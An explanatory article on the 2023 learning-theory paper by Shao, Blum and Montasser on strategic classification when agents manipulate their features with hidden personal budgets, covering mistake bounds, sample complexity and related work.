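# Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation: the 2023 paper by Han Shao, Avrim Blum and Omar Montasser

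## The problem, the model and what the learner can see

Strategic classification is a branch of learning theory that studies classifiers when people change their behaviour in response to them. When a university publishes an admission rule, applicants may retake the SAT (a standardised test used by many American colleges), take easier classes to raise their grade average, or change schools. When a bank scores loan applications, applicants may open or close credit cards. These changes improve the applicants' numbers but not their prospects of graduating or repaying, so a rule that was accurate on old records can fail on new applications. The goal of the learner (the institution or the algorithm it runs) is to find a rule that stays accurate after people react to it.

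Some people can do more of this than others. Retaking the SAT costs money, and a student from a poor family may be able to afford fewer attempts than a wealthy one. The university does not know how many attempts either could afford. In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) ask how many errors, or how many sampled applicants, it takes to learn a good classifier when people differ in how much they can manipulate and the learner never sees those limits. The paper, from the NeurIPS 2023 machine learning conference, consists of definitions, algorithms and proofs, with no experiments.

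### Agents and their responses

A feature vector x lists the facts used to make a decision, such as test scores and grades. A classifier h maps every possible feature vector to +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The learner starts with a known, finite set of candidate classifiers, called the hypothesis class H, and |H| is the number of classifiers in it. One candidate might be "accept anyone with a credit score of at least 650".

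In ordinary classification an example is a pair: features and a true label. Here it is a triple (x, u, y), which the field calls an agent. The label y records whether the person really is qualified. The manipulation set u contains all the feature vectors to which this person could change x. Once the learner deploys h, the agent follows a fixed rule:

- If h accepts x, the agent stays at x.
- If h rejects x but accepts at least one point of u, the agent moves to such a point.
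- If h rejects x and every point of u, the agent stays at x, because moving would gain nothing.

The place where the agent ends up is the manipulated feature vector, written Δ. The label y does not change on the way.

Most of the paper concerns ball manipulation, where u consists of every point within a personal radius r of x, measured by a known distance. An agent who moves goes to the nearest accepted point. Suppose an applicant has a credit score of 620 and can raise it by up to 40 points. If the bank's threshold is 650, she presents a score of 650 and gets the loan, but if it is 670, she stays at 620 and the bank turns her down. A second applicant at 620 with a radius of 10 stays at 620 in both cases.

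The strategic loss of h on an agent is 1 if the decision at the manipulated features differs from the true label, and 0 otherwise. Written out by cases:

| True label y | Decision of h at x | Can the agent reach an accepted point? | Strategic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | accept | no need | 0 |
| +1 | reject | yes | 0 |
| +1 | reject | no | 1 |
| −1 | accept | no need | 1 |
| −1 | reject | yes | 1 |
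| −1 | reject | no | 0 |

Manipulation hurts the learner only when the agent is unqualified, as Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) note about the same loss in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*. A university can therefore set its admission standard deliberately high and rely on qualified applicants to manipulate their features to meet it. The loss does not include the burden this places on them.

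### One round, and four amounts of feedback

At the start of each round, the environment picks an agent, and in one version the learner sees the agent's original features x. The learner then deploys a classifier f, which may be any function from features to labels and need not belong to H. The agent sees f and responds. Afterwards the learner sees the decision, the true label and, depending on the version, some information about x and Δ. The learner makes a mistake if the decision and the true label differ. The learner may also choose f at random, in which case the agent responds to the classifier drawn.

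Shao and colleagues distinguish four versions by what the learner sees before and after choosing f. The symbol ⊥ means "no information".

- **(x, Δ).** The learner sees x first and Δ afterwards. A teacher who sets a take-home essay knows from class what each student can do, but has to grade the essay that comes in, and ChatGPT or a parent may have helped with it. A lender that is thinking of serving a particular group may likewise have statistics on the group before it designs the test.
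- **(⊥, (x, Δ)).** The learner sees both, but only after choosing f. Many colleges count only an applicant's best SAT result and still require the applicant to submit all of them.
- **(⊥, Δ).** The learner sees only what the agent finally presents.
- **(⊥, ⊥).** The learner sees neither, and has only the decision and the true label to go on.

Each step down this list takes information away, so learning can only get harder or stay as hard. Under ball manipulation, a learner who knows x and the decision can work out Δ without knowing the radius, because an accepted agent ends up at the accepted point nearest to x and a rejected one stays at x. So (x, Δ) and (⊥, (x, Δ)) give the same information and differ only in when the learner sees x. Agents who cannot get accepted do not move, so the learner in (⊥, Δ) still sees the true features of everyone it rejects, though not necessarily of those it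 accepts.

Because the learner does not see the set u, it cannot use empirical risk minimisation, the standard way of training a classifier. That method computes the error of every candidate on a labelled sample and keeps a candidate with the smallest error. To compute a candidate's strategic loss on a past agent, the learner would have to know whether the candidate accepts some point of u. Suppose the bank used a threshold of 650 and rejected a creditworthy applicant at 620. Her radius must be below 30, so a threshold of 660 would have rejected her too. A threshold of 640 would have accepted her if her radius is at least 20, but the bank cannot tell from its records whether it is. To find out, it would have had to use 640 on her instead of 650.

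### What counts as success

Shao and colleagues assume throughout that the problem is realizable, meaning that some target classifier h* in H makes no mistakes once agents have responded to it. The same classifier may be wrong about the original features. For example, if h* is the threshold of 650, then of the two applicants at 620, only the one with radius 40 can reach it. That applicant must therefore have the label +1 and the one with radius 10 must have −1, although no function of the original score could tell them apart.

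In another respect the assumption is strong. In the credit example, it requires a threshold that every qualified applicant can reach and no unqualified applicant can. If money can raise an applicant's score more than merit does, there may be no such threshold. This is a particular concern in the motivating example of rich and poor students, and the paper leaves the non-realizable case to future work.

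Shao and colleagues measure how hard learning is in two settings. In the online setting, an adversary chooses the agents, and the mistake bound is the smallest number B such that some algorithm makes at most B mistakes on every realizable sequence of any length. In the distributional setting, the agents are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The learner goes through the same rounds, then outputs a classifier for future use. The sample complexity is the smallest number of agents some algorithm needs to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose expected strategic loss is at most ε.

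Without manipulation, both quantities are small. The Halving algorithm keeps a version space, the set of candidates that no observation has yet ruled out, and predicts by majority vote among them. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining candidates, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, which means no more than 19 for a million candidates.

A candidate whose error exceeds ε classifies m independent random examples all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). The probability that at least one such candidate in H does so is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm), which falls to δ once m reaches (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε. For a million candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 1,700 examples are enough. Without further assumptions about the structure of the class, neither logarithm can be improved.

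The learner can also use a strategy that works in all four feedback settings. It deploys one candidate until that candidate makes a mistake, then discards it and tries the next. The target never makes a mistake, so the learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes, or 999,999 with a million candidates. A standard conversion of this mistake bound gives a sample complexity of roughly |H|/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

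The paper studies whether a logarithmic bound still holds when people manipulate in ways the learner cannot see, or whether trying the candidates one by one is about the best possible approach. Earlier work gave reason for pessimism. According to Shao and colleagues, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang showed in 2023 that the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to |H| when the learner sees only Δ, even if it knows every possible manipulation.

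### Earlier models of gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its name and its basic game. Its example is the number of books in a household, which predicts success at school until parents learn that it is being used and buy books that nobody reads. In the game, Jury publishes a classifier and Contestant may then change the input at a cost. Changing the classification from −1 to +1 is worth 2 to Contestant, who therefore changes the input only if doing so costs less than 2. In the later notation, u is the set of points that cost less than 2 to reach.

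The models differ in who knows this set. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, a single cost function applies to everyone, and Jury knows it. Jury also trains on features that nobody has manipulated yet. It can therefore calculate how each person in the sample would respond to any classifier, and solve the whole problem at once. The computation can still be hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal algorithm for one natural family of costs, but for general costs even approximating the optimum closely is NP-hard. Shao and colleagues bound the number of mistakes and samples instead of computing time.

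Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, had already let manipulation costs differ between agents and be unknown to the learner. Their learner sees only the manipulated features and the label, as in the setting (⊥, Δ). This is enough because they also assume that classifiers are linear, that an agent's gain grows with its linear score, and that only agents with label −1 manipulate (spammers, for example, but not honest senders). Under conditions on the costs that squared Euclidean distance satisfies, the learner's loss is a convex function of the classifier's weights, so the learner can improve the weights in small steps.

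Dong and colleagues also measure success differently. They bound the Stackelberg regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss the best fixed classifier would have had with agents responding to it. If a perfect classifier exists and the loss counts errors, this regret equals the number of mistakes. But they work with linear classifiers and the convex losses of logistic regression and support vector machines, so their guarantee does not translate into a mistake bound for an arbitrary finite H.

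The most closely related paper is *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations* (Lechner, Urner and Ben-David, 2023), which also hides the manipulations from the learner but uses a different loss. The two losses differ only when the classifier rejects a qualified applicant at x and she manipulates her way to acceptance. Shao and colleagues assign this case a loss of 0 because the decision is correct. Lechner and colleagues assign it a loss of 1 because the classifier has forced a deserving person to misrepresent herself, an effect known as social burden. Their loss is therefore always at least as large as that of Shao and colleagues.

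Under the loss of Lechner and colleagues, a perfect classifier must label everyone's original features correctly and give nobody a reason to change them, which rules out the pair of applicants at 620 described above. Anyone who cares about what applicants go through will prefer this loss. The loss of Shao and colleagues suits an institution that cares only about whom it admits.

Lechner and colleagues also model the timing of labels more realistically. A university, for example, waits years to learn whether the students it admitted will graduate. In the Lechner protocol, the learner gets one labelled sample of unmanipulated features at the start, and after that only unlabelled, manipulated features. Shao and colleagues give the learner the true label after every round, even for people it has just rejected.

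### If agents cannot see the classifier

All of this assumes that agents know the deployed classifier exactly. Institutions often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming, though Hardt and colleagues warned that secrets leak and that outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) analyze how secrecy affects the number of mistakes. Their agents know only past classifiers, much as applicants know last year's cutoff scores, and respond to a weighted average of them. Every round, each past classifier's weight is multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a γ near 1 means a long memory.

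In this model, hiding the classifier from agents increases the learner's mistakes in the worst case by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), or by a factor k_in, the largest number of different starting points from which agents can reach the same feature vector. The proof of the first factor uses a collection of small stars, each with a centre and two leaves. Candidate classifier i accepts the right leaf of star i and the left leaf of every other star. If agents see the classifier, the learner can begin by accepting all left leaves. Its first mistake identifies star i, and it makes no more mistakes after that. If agents go by history, those at the centre of star i keep moving to the left leaf after the learner has switched to the right one. The learner therefore keeps making mistakes for about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, until the old rule has faded from the agents' memory, even though it already knows the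 correct classifier.

Even trying the candidates one by one fails without changes, because the target classifier can make mistakes while agents are still responding to the candidates tried before it. Shao, Xie and Yang fix this by accepting every point that any remaining candidate accepts, which brings the number of mistakes back to the order of |H|.

The factor k_in has a different origin. Agents with outdated information may move even when no move can help them, and then a rejected agent no longer reveals x. This alone can multiply the mistakes by k_in, even if the classifier is public. The 2023 model's assumption that agents stay put when moving can't help them therefore matters a good deal.

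These results do not carry over directly to hidden personal manipulation, because they assume that the learner knows which moves are possible from each feature vector. The lower bounds also apply only to learners that do not randomise, and the results depend on agents who act confidently on outdated information. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study cautious agents instead. The institution announces a set of possible classifiers, one of which it will use, and an agent moves only to a point that all of them accept. For example, a firm might say that its interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, so that candidates who are good at only one must prepare for both or give up. In that model, a well-chosen set can give higher accuracy than either full disclosure or complete secrecy. Whether an institution gains by withholding its classifier therefore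 depends on how people act when they are unsure, a question the 2023 model avoids by assuming that agents see the classifier.

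## Counting mistakes when agents arrive one at a time

Let d(x, h) be the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier h accepts. It is 0 if h accepts x itself and infinite if h accepts nothing. Under ball manipulation, an agent at x with radius r gets a positive decision from h exactly when d(x, h) ≤ r.

A learner who knows x can compute this distance for every candidate and order the candidates from nearest to farthest. The candidates that would accept the agent are those within her hidden radius. So if the deployed candidate accepts her, all nearer ones would also accept her, and if it rejects her, all farther ones would also reject her. This is how the bank in the earlier example could tell that a threshold of 660 would also have rejected the applicant rejected at 650.

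### Strategic Halving

For the setting (x, Δ), in which the learner sees x first, Shao and colleagues propose an algorithm called Strategic Halving. In each round the learner does the following:

1. It computes d(x, h) for every candidate h in the version space.
2. It deploys the candidate f whose distance is the median.
3. If f rejects a qualified agent, it discards every candidate at distance d(x, f) or more.
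4. If f accepts an unqualified agent, it discards every candidate at distance d(x, f) or less.
5. If f makes no mistake, it discards nothing.

The algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. The bound follows from the candidates that each mistake rules out. In a false rejection, the agent has label +1 but f rejects her, so d(x, f) > r. The target h* accepts her, so d(x, h*) ≤ r. Every candidate at least as far away as f would also have wrongly rejected her, so none of them is the target. In a false acceptance, d(x, f) ≤ r and d(x, h*) > r. Every candidate at least as near as f would also have wrongly accepted the agent, so none of those is the target either.

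Because f is at the median, each mistake removes at least half of the remaining candidates in either case. The target is never removed, so at least one candidate always remains. Since at most |H|/2^m candidates remain after m mistakes, m is at most log₂|H|, the same bound as for ordinary Halving without manipulation. No algorithm can improve on this logarithmic bound in general, because ordinary classification is the special case in which every radius is 0. A standard conversion also gives a nearly logarithmic bound on the number of random samples needed.

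A correct round gives the learner no grounds for discarding any candidate. If f rightly accepts a qualified agent, all nearer candidates would also have been right, but the farther ones might have been right or wrong. If f rightly rejects an unqualified agent, the nearer ones are uncertain instead.

Suppose there are eight candidate cut-offs on a test, 50, 60 and so on up to 120, and the target is 110. When there are two middle distances, the learner takes the lower. The first agent has a score of 55, a radius of 30 and the label −1. The second has a score of 85, a radius of 20 and the same label.

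| Cut-off | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 55 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| Distance from 85 | discarded | discarded | discarded | discarded | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 |

For the first agent the lower middle distance is 25, so the learner deploys the cut-off 80. She raises her score to 80 and the learner wrongly accepts her. She could also have passed 50, 60 or 70, so the learner rules out all four cut-offs, which leaves 90 to 120. It deploys 100 for the second agent, wrongly accepts her when she reaches it, and rules out 90 and 100. From then on the learner deploys 110 and makes no more mistakes, although it never finds out whether 120 is the target. It makes two mistakes in total, within the bound of three. Trying the cut-offs in order from 50 upwards could have led to six.

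Cut-offs on a single score are an easy class because all agents rank them in the same order. The learner could deploy the middle cut-off without looking at x and still discard half of the remaining cut-offs after each mistake. With several features, the order can differ between agents. The rule nearest to an applicant with good grades may be the farthest from one with good test scores, so the median depends on who is applying. Strategic Halving then has to choose a classifier for each agent before she responds. A teacher who knows her students might be able to do that, but a university that publishes one rule for all its applicants can't.

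### When x comes too late

In the setting (⊥, (x, Δ)), the learner still sees x, but only after deploying f. Shao and colleagues show how much this matters using a star with a centre and n leaves, where each leaf is at distance 1 from the centre and 2 from every other leaf. There are n candidate classifiers, and candidate i accepts only leaf i.

If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can work out f in advance and pick the agent to suit:

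- If f rejects every point, the adversary sends a qualified agent at the centre with radius 1. Every candidate would have accepted her, since its leaf is within reach. The learner makes a mistake and can discard nothing.
- If f accepts the centre, the adversary sends an unqualified agent at the centre with radius 0. Every candidate would have rejected her, so again the learner can discard nothing.
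- If f rejects the centre but accepts some leaf i, the adversary sends an unqualified agent at leaf i with radius 0. Only candidate i would have made this mistake, and the learner discards that one.

The learner thus makes n − 1 mistakes in the first n − 1 rounds. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023) point out in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* that ordinary Halving does even worse. Only one candidate accepts any given leaf, so the majority vote rejects everything. The adversary can send the same qualified agent at the centre for ever, and the learner makes a mistake every time without discarding any candidate.

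A learner that sees x first and runs Strategic Halving makes at most one mistake on the same star, for any number of leaves from three up. For an agent at the centre, all candidates are at distance 1 and treat her as the target does, so the learner is right whichever it deploys. For an agent at leaf i, candidate i is at distance 0 and the rest are at distance 2. The median is 2, so the learner deploys one of the rest. That is a mistake only if i is the target and the agent's radius is below 2. After that mistake, the learner discards every candidate at distance 2 or more, which leaves only the target.

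### Random choices do not remove the problem

The adversary's attack on the star depends on knowing which leaf the learner will accept. The learner can hide that leaf by drawing f at random, because the adversary then knows the probabilities but not the draw. Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, analyze a learner that deploys a random member of the version space, in a model where the learner knows which moves are possible. On the star, if m candidates remain and an unqualified agent arrives at leaf i, this learner accepts that leaf with probability 1/m. It still sees leaf i with the label −1 whatever it deployed, so it can discard candidate i even if it made no mistake. The expected number of mistakes is then at most 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/2, which is less than ln n, or under 14 for a million leaves. The same calculation holds with hidden radii if the learner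 sees x after each round.

To handle learners that make random choices as well, Shao and colleagues add a point to each arm of the star, nine tenths of the way from the centre to the leaf. The centre is 0 and the leaves are the unit vectors e₁, …, eₙ, so the new points are 0.9e₁, …, 0.9eₙ. Distances are Euclidean. Candidate i still accepts only eᵢ.

Suppose an agent at 0.9eᵢ has the label −1. If her radius is 0, candidate i would rightly reject her and may be the target. If her radius is 0.1, she can reach eᵢ, so candidate i would wrongly accept her and can't be the target. The learner sees her position and label but not her radius, so it can't tell these cases apart. It has to deploy a classifier that accepts eᵢ but not 0.9eᵢ and see whether she moves. If she moves, the learner has made a mistake and can discard candidate i. If she stays, i is the target in this construction.

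The proof sets up n environments, one for each possible target, and runs the same learner in all of them with the same random draws. Let eᵢ be the leaf that the learner is most likely to accept in the current round. In every environment the adversary sends an unqualified agent at 0.9eᵢ, with radius 0 in environment i and radius 0.1 in the others. The learner observes the same things everywhere until it draws a classifier that accepts eᵢ but not 0.9eᵢ. It then identifies the target in environment i, which drops out, and makes a mistake in all the others, which remain indistinguishable. Each such mistake removes only one environment, so the learner has made at least n − 1 mistakes in the last one left.

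A learner might try to avoid mistakes by deploying classifiers outside H, which accept the centre or one of the new points, or reject everything. Whenever the learner deploys one of these with probability at least 1/(2(n + 2)), the adversary sends an agent that all the candidates classify correctly and that classifier misclassifies. The learner therefore makes a mistake with probability at least 1/(2(n + 2)) in every round until it finds the target.

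Shao and colleagues state the resulting lower bound as |H| − 1. However, the environment that survives to the end can depend on the learner's draws. If the adversary must fix the target before the first round, the argument guarantees an average of (n − 1)/2 mistakes over the possible targets, which still grows in proportion to |H|. A learner who tries the candidates in random order makes no more mistakes than that on average.

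### How long the adversary needs

On the star, the adversary forces a deterministic learner to make a mistake in every round. Against a randomised learner, the construction above may take about 2n rounds to produce one mistake, and so about 2n² rounds to produce them all. For a thousand candidates, that is two million rounds.

A simple algorithm shows that no adversary can force mistakes much faster. It works like Strategic Halving, but the learner can't compute a median without x, so it deploys a random member of the version space instead. After a mistake, the learner sees x and discards candidates by the same rules as before. Over T rounds, the algorithm makes at most min(√(4 ln|H| · T), |H| − 1) mistakes in expectation.

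The second term holds because every mistake removes at least the candidate that made it. For the first, let p be the fraction of remaining candidates that would misclassify the current agent. The learner makes a mistake with probability p. When it does, the candidate it drew is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones, and the learner discards that candidate and all the wrong ones on one side of it in the ordering. With probability at least one half, this removes at least half of the wrong candidates. So with probability at least p/2 the version space shrinks by a fraction of at least p/2, and the logarithm of its size falls by at least p²/4 on average. The logarithm starts at ln|H| and can't go below 0, so the sum of p² over all rounds is at most 4 ln|H| in expectation. The expected number of mistakes is the expected sum of p over all rounds. Given the limit on the squares, this sum is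 largest when p is the same in every round, which gives a bound of √(4 ln|H| · T).

The adversary thus faces a trade-off. The more candidates misclassify an agent, the more likely the agent is to cause a mistake, but the more candidates that mistake will probably remove. With a thousand candidates, the bound reaches 999 only after about 36,000 rounds, which is |H|²/(4 ln|H|). Up to constant and logarithmic factors, |H|² rounds are therefore both necessary and sufficient to force all the mistakes.

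The bounds are less tight for shorter runs. After 10,000 rounds with a thousand candidates, the upper bound allows the algorithm as many as 526 mistakes, while the construction with the points 0.9eᵢ guarantees only about 5.

The lower bound of |H| − 1 also applies in the settings (⊥, Δ) and (⊥, ⊥), because they give the learner less information. Trying the candidates one by one still makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes, so this strategy is optimal in both settings up to a constant factor. The algorithm with the square-root bound does not work in these settings, because after a false acceptance the learner needs x to decide which candidates to discard.

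### Randomisation when the learner knows the possible moves

We can test how much of this difficulty comes from the hidden radii by giving the learner a manipulation graph, which has an arrow from x to x′ if an agent at x can move to x′. Agents with the same features then have the same options, and the learner knows these options but sees only Δ. Let k be the largest number of points any agent can move to.

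For deterministic learners, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang prove that the star still forces k − 1 mistakes. They also give an algorithm that makes at most (k + 2) ln|H| mistakes, which is far below |H| when each agent has only a few options. Instead of taking a majority vote, it accepts a point if at least a fraction 1/(k + 2) of the remaining candidates accept it. Each mistake then removes at least that fraction of the candidates. They left open whether the number of mistakes must also grow with k for a randomised learner. The bound of ln n on the star gave some reason to think it might not.

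Hutton and colleagues show that a learner that deploys only members of H can be forced to make at least min(T/2, n/4) mistakes in expectation over T rounds. Their graph has points u₁, …, uₙ and p₁, …, pₙ, and an agent at uᵢ can reach every p except pᵢ. Candidate i in H accepts only pᵢ. The adversary picks a hidden index i* and sends unqualified agents who start at the matching u. If the learner deploys any candidate other than i*, the agent moves to the point that candidate accepts, and the learner makes a mistake. The learner sees only where the agent ended up, which rules out one index.

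The learner can get around this by accepting everyone. The agent then has no reason to move, so the learner sees where she started and identifies the target after one mistake. To prevent this, the adversary checks how likely the learner is to deploy a classifier of this kind. If the probability is above about 1/√T, the adversary sends a different agent, whom that classifier gets wrong and all the candidates get right. This forces any learner to make on the order of min(n, √T) mistakes. A graph in which everyone can move one step is ball manipulation with radius 1 for all, so the bound also holds for hidden radii in the setting (⊥, Δ). There it is stronger than the 2023 bound for runs shorter than n² rounds.

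The matching algorithm accepts everyone with probability √(ln n/T) and otherwise deploys a random surviving candidate. When it accepts everyone, it sees x, uses the graph to work out which candidates would have been wrong, and discards them. Hutton and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes is at most about 2√(T ln n), and they extend the upper and lower bounds to infinite classes by using a dimension in place of n. With a thousand candidates and a thousand rounds, the upper bound is about 166 mistakes, whereas the star forces a deterministic learner to make 999. Randomising therefore helps in short runs, but once T is well above n², it improves the worst case by at most a constant factor.

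Randomising has a more lasting benefit when no candidate is perfect. According to Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, a deterministic learner may then make k times as many mistakes as the best candidate. Hutton and colleagues give a randomised algorithm whose expected number of mistakes exceeds the best candidate's by only on the order of √(T ln|H|), the same rate as without manipulation. It too accepts everyone from time to time, but it also learns whenever it rejects someone, because a rejected agent has not moved. This result requires agents to see which classifier the learner has drawn. If they know only the probabilities and respond to those, a factor proportional to k returns.

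The bound 2√(T ln n) is the same as the bound of Shao and colleagues for hidden radii, √(4 ln|H| · T), but the two learners have different information. The first knows the possible moves and risks mistakes by accepting everyone to see x. The second sees x after every round but never learns the radius, so accepting everyone would not help it. In the construction with the points 0.9eᵢ, it already sees when an unqualified agent is at 0.9eᵢ, and accepting her would not show whether she could have reached eᵢ.

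## Learning from a random sample of agents

When the agents come at random from a fixed distribution, only the classifier that the learner outputs at the end matters. The learner can therefore make mistakes freely while it learns, whereas every mistake counts when an adversary picks the agents. A bank, for example, might accept some bad loans in a pilot scheme in one city to find a rule for the whole country.

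### From few mistakes to few samples

An online algorithm that makes few mistakes also needs few samples, by a standard argument. Suppose the algorithm makes at most B mistakes and changes its classifier only after a mistake. The learner runs it on random agents and outputs the first classifier that correctly classifies (1/ε) ln(B/δ) agents in a row. A classifier with loss above ε passes this test with probability at most δ/B. The algorithm uses about B classifiers, so the probability that any classifier with loss above ε passes is at most about δ. The learner needs about (B/ε) ln(B/δ) agents in total, because by then one of the classifiers must have passed the test.

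For the setting (x, Δ), Shao and colleagues apply this to Strategic Halving, whose mistake bound B is log₂|H|. The number of agents needed is then of the order of (log|H|/ε) · log(log|H|/δ). With a million candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner goes through at most 20 classifiers before one classifies about 600 agents in a row without a mistake, so 12,000 agents are enough. Without manipulation, about 1,700 were enough. If the learner instead tries the candidates one by one, the same argument gives a bound of about 1.7 billion agents.

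This proof has a gap. Strategic Halving deploys the candidate at the median distance from x, so it can switch candidates from one agent to the next even when it has made no mistake. The object that survives the 600 agents is therefore a rule for choosing a classifier once x is known. Such a rule is enough for a teacher who will also know her future students before she sets their essays. But the paper defines the output as a single classifier, and the proof does not provide one with this guarantee.

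### Why a single candidate is not enough

In the setting (⊥, (x, Δ)), where the learner sees x only after deploying its classifier, it matters a great deal whether the learner must output a member of H (a proper learner) or may output any classifier (an improper one). Shao and colleagues prove that a proper learner can need on the order of |H|/ε agents.

Their construction uses agents who each rank the n candidates in a random order. Candidate i accepts only the unit vector eᵢ. The agents that matter start near the origin, at points whose coordinates are 0, 1, …, n − 1 in some order, scaled so that the point has length 0.1. The distance from such a point x to eᵢ is √(1.01 − 2xᵢ), so a larger i-th coordinate makes candidate i nearer, and putting the coordinates in a random order gives a random ranking.

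A fraction 3nε of the agents are qualified, and each starts at a random point of this kind. Each can reach every candidate except the farthest, which she can reach only if it is the target. All other agents are unqualified and sit at the origin, unable to move, so every candidate correctly rejects them. The target therefore makes no mistakes. Any other candidate wrongly rejects the qualified agents for whom it is the farthest, who make up 1/n of the qualified agents, or 3ε of all agents. Since this is more than ε, a proper learner must find the target.

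The learner can identify the target only slowly. If it deploys a candidate that is not the farthest from the agent, she gets accepted whatever the target is. Her response depends on the target only if the learner deploys the farthest candidate. If she then gets accepted, that candidate is the target, and if not, the learner can rule it out. Because the learner chooses before it sees x, it deploys the farthest candidate with probability 3ε in each round, and each time it does, it learns only whether that one candidate is the target. Shao and colleagues conclude that the learner needs at least (⌊n/2⌋ − 1)/(6ε) agents, which is about 830,000 for a thousand candidates and ε = 0.0001.

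This bound is for learners that succeed with probability 7/8. In the paper's theorems, 7/8 appears where the definition has the failure probability δ, but the proofs use it as the probability of success. The construction requires ε to be at most 1/(3n), since the share 3nε can't exceed 1, so the bound does not show that a proper learner needs |H|/ε agents when the class is large and the permitted error is moderate.

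An improper learner can solve this example without any data by outputting a classifier that accepts both e₁ and e₂. At most one of the two can be the farthest from any given agent, so every qualified agent can reach at least one of them, while the agents at the origin still can't reach either.

The same example shows that the gap in the proof for (x, Δ) is real. With three or more candidates, the one at the median distance is never the farthest, so Strategic Halving, which deploys that median candidate for each agent, makes no mistakes and discards nothing. But if the learner uses one of the deployed candidates for every agent, the loss is 3ε unless that candidate is the target.

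### Deploying several candidates at once

Shao and colleagues use this idea in a general algorithm for (⊥, (x, Δ)). The union of several candidates is the classifier that accepts a point if at least one of them does. An agent's distance to the union is her distance to the nearest candidate, so adding candidates makes the classifier easier to reach. The learner can't compute a median without x, but it can control how lenient its classifier is by choosing how many candidates to combine.

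With m candidates left in the version space, each round goes as follows:

1. The learner picks a number k at random from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to at most m/2.
2. It draws k candidates at random from the version space and deploys their union f.
3. If f makes a mistake, the learner discards candidates by the same rules as in Strategic Halving.

After T rounds, the learner picks one round at random, draws two candidates from the version space at the start of that round, and outputs their union.

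The learner uses powers of two to catch errors that few candidates make. Suppose 1,024 candidates remain and 8 of them would wrongly accept a certain unqualified agent. A single random candidate is one of the 8 with probability 1/128, so the learner would usually learn nothing from this agent by deploying just one. A union of 512 candidates would almost certainly make a mistake, but it would probably contain one of the nearest of the 8, and the learner could discard only that one and any nearer ones. A union of 64 is about right. It contains at least one of the 8 with probability 39%, and usually no more than one or two, so a mistake has a fair chance of exposing at least half of the 8.

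The learner does not know which k is right for an agent, but one of the roughly log₂ m possible values always is. Shao and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1/(80 log₂ m), the learner discards at least half of the candidates that would wrongly accept an unqualified agent, however few of them there are.

Unions do not help with qualified agents. A candidate that wrongly rejects a qualified agent is too far away for her to reach, and a union makes the same mistake only if all its members are too far away. So the learner has to rely on k = 1, where it uses a single candidate. If a fraction q of the candidates would wrongly reject her, the probability that the learner picks k = 1 and then draws one of the nearer half of these candidates is about q/(2 log₂ m). The resulting mistake removes at least a fraction q/2 of the version space. The expected progress is therefore proportional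 to q², compared with q for unqualified agents.

The learner therefore outputs the union of two candidates. If a fraction q of the candidates would wrongly reject a qualified agent, the union rejects her with probability q², because both candidates must reject her. When q is a tenth, one random candidate rejects her with probability 10%, and the union with probability 1%. The union wrongly accepts an unqualified agent if either candidate does, but this at most doubles the error. The loss of the output is now proportional to the learner's progress in both cases.

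In each round, the expected fraction of the version space that the learner discards is at least the expected loss of a two-candidate union divided by 320 log₂|H|. The target is never discarded, so these fractions add up to at most ln|H|. The average loss over the T rounds is then at most 320 log₂|H| · ln|H| / T, and the output from a round picked at random has at most this expected loss. The factor log₂|H| comes from having to guess k, and the factor ln|H| comes from the number of times the version space can shrink.

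To turn a small expected loss into a guarantee that holds with high probability, the learner repeats the procedure up to about log(2/δ) times and tests each output on new agents. Each test needs new agents because the learner can only find out how an agent responds to a classifier by deploying that classifier on the agent. In total, the learner needs on the order of log(1/δ) · (log²|H| + log(1/δ))/ε agents.

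Because of the constant 320, the algorithm's guarantee improves on trying the candidates one by one only for classes with at least several thousand candidates. For an expected loss of 0.01 and a million candidates, the bound is about 8.8 million agents, compared with 1.7 billion for trying them one by one. For a thousand candidates, the bound is about 2.2 million, while trying them one by one takes fewer than a million. The algorithm could perform much better than its bound.

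In the online version of this setting, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to |H|. The new algorithm is consistent with that because it makes many mistakes by design. A large union accepts many people it shouldn't, and the deployed classifiers have no guarantee of their own. The online lower bound also depends on an adversary who keeps sending the agent that the learner is most likely to get wrong. In that construction, the agents are at the points 0.9eᵢ, and each wrong candidate misclassifies the agents on only one arm of the star. If random agents are spread evenly over a thousand arms, a wrong candidate has a loss of about 0.001. If most of them are on a few arms, the learner soon finds out whether the candidates there are wrong.

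### When the learner sees only where agents end up

After a false acceptance in the setting (⊥, Δ), the learner usually sees only the point the agent moved to. It can discard the candidates that accept this point, but it can't tell which of the others accept a point nearer to where she started.

Shao and colleagues prove a lower bound for conservative algorithms, which use information only from rounds in which they make a mistake. All the algorithms described so far are conservative. The construction again uses shuffled points near the origin. A fraction 1 − 6ε of the agents are qualified and can reach every candidate. The rest are unqualified, and each can reach exactly the candidates that are nearer to her than the target is. Any wrong candidate is nearer than the target to half of these unqualified agents, so it has a loss of 3ε. An improper output does not help here, because every classifier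 other than the target has a loss of at least 3ε.

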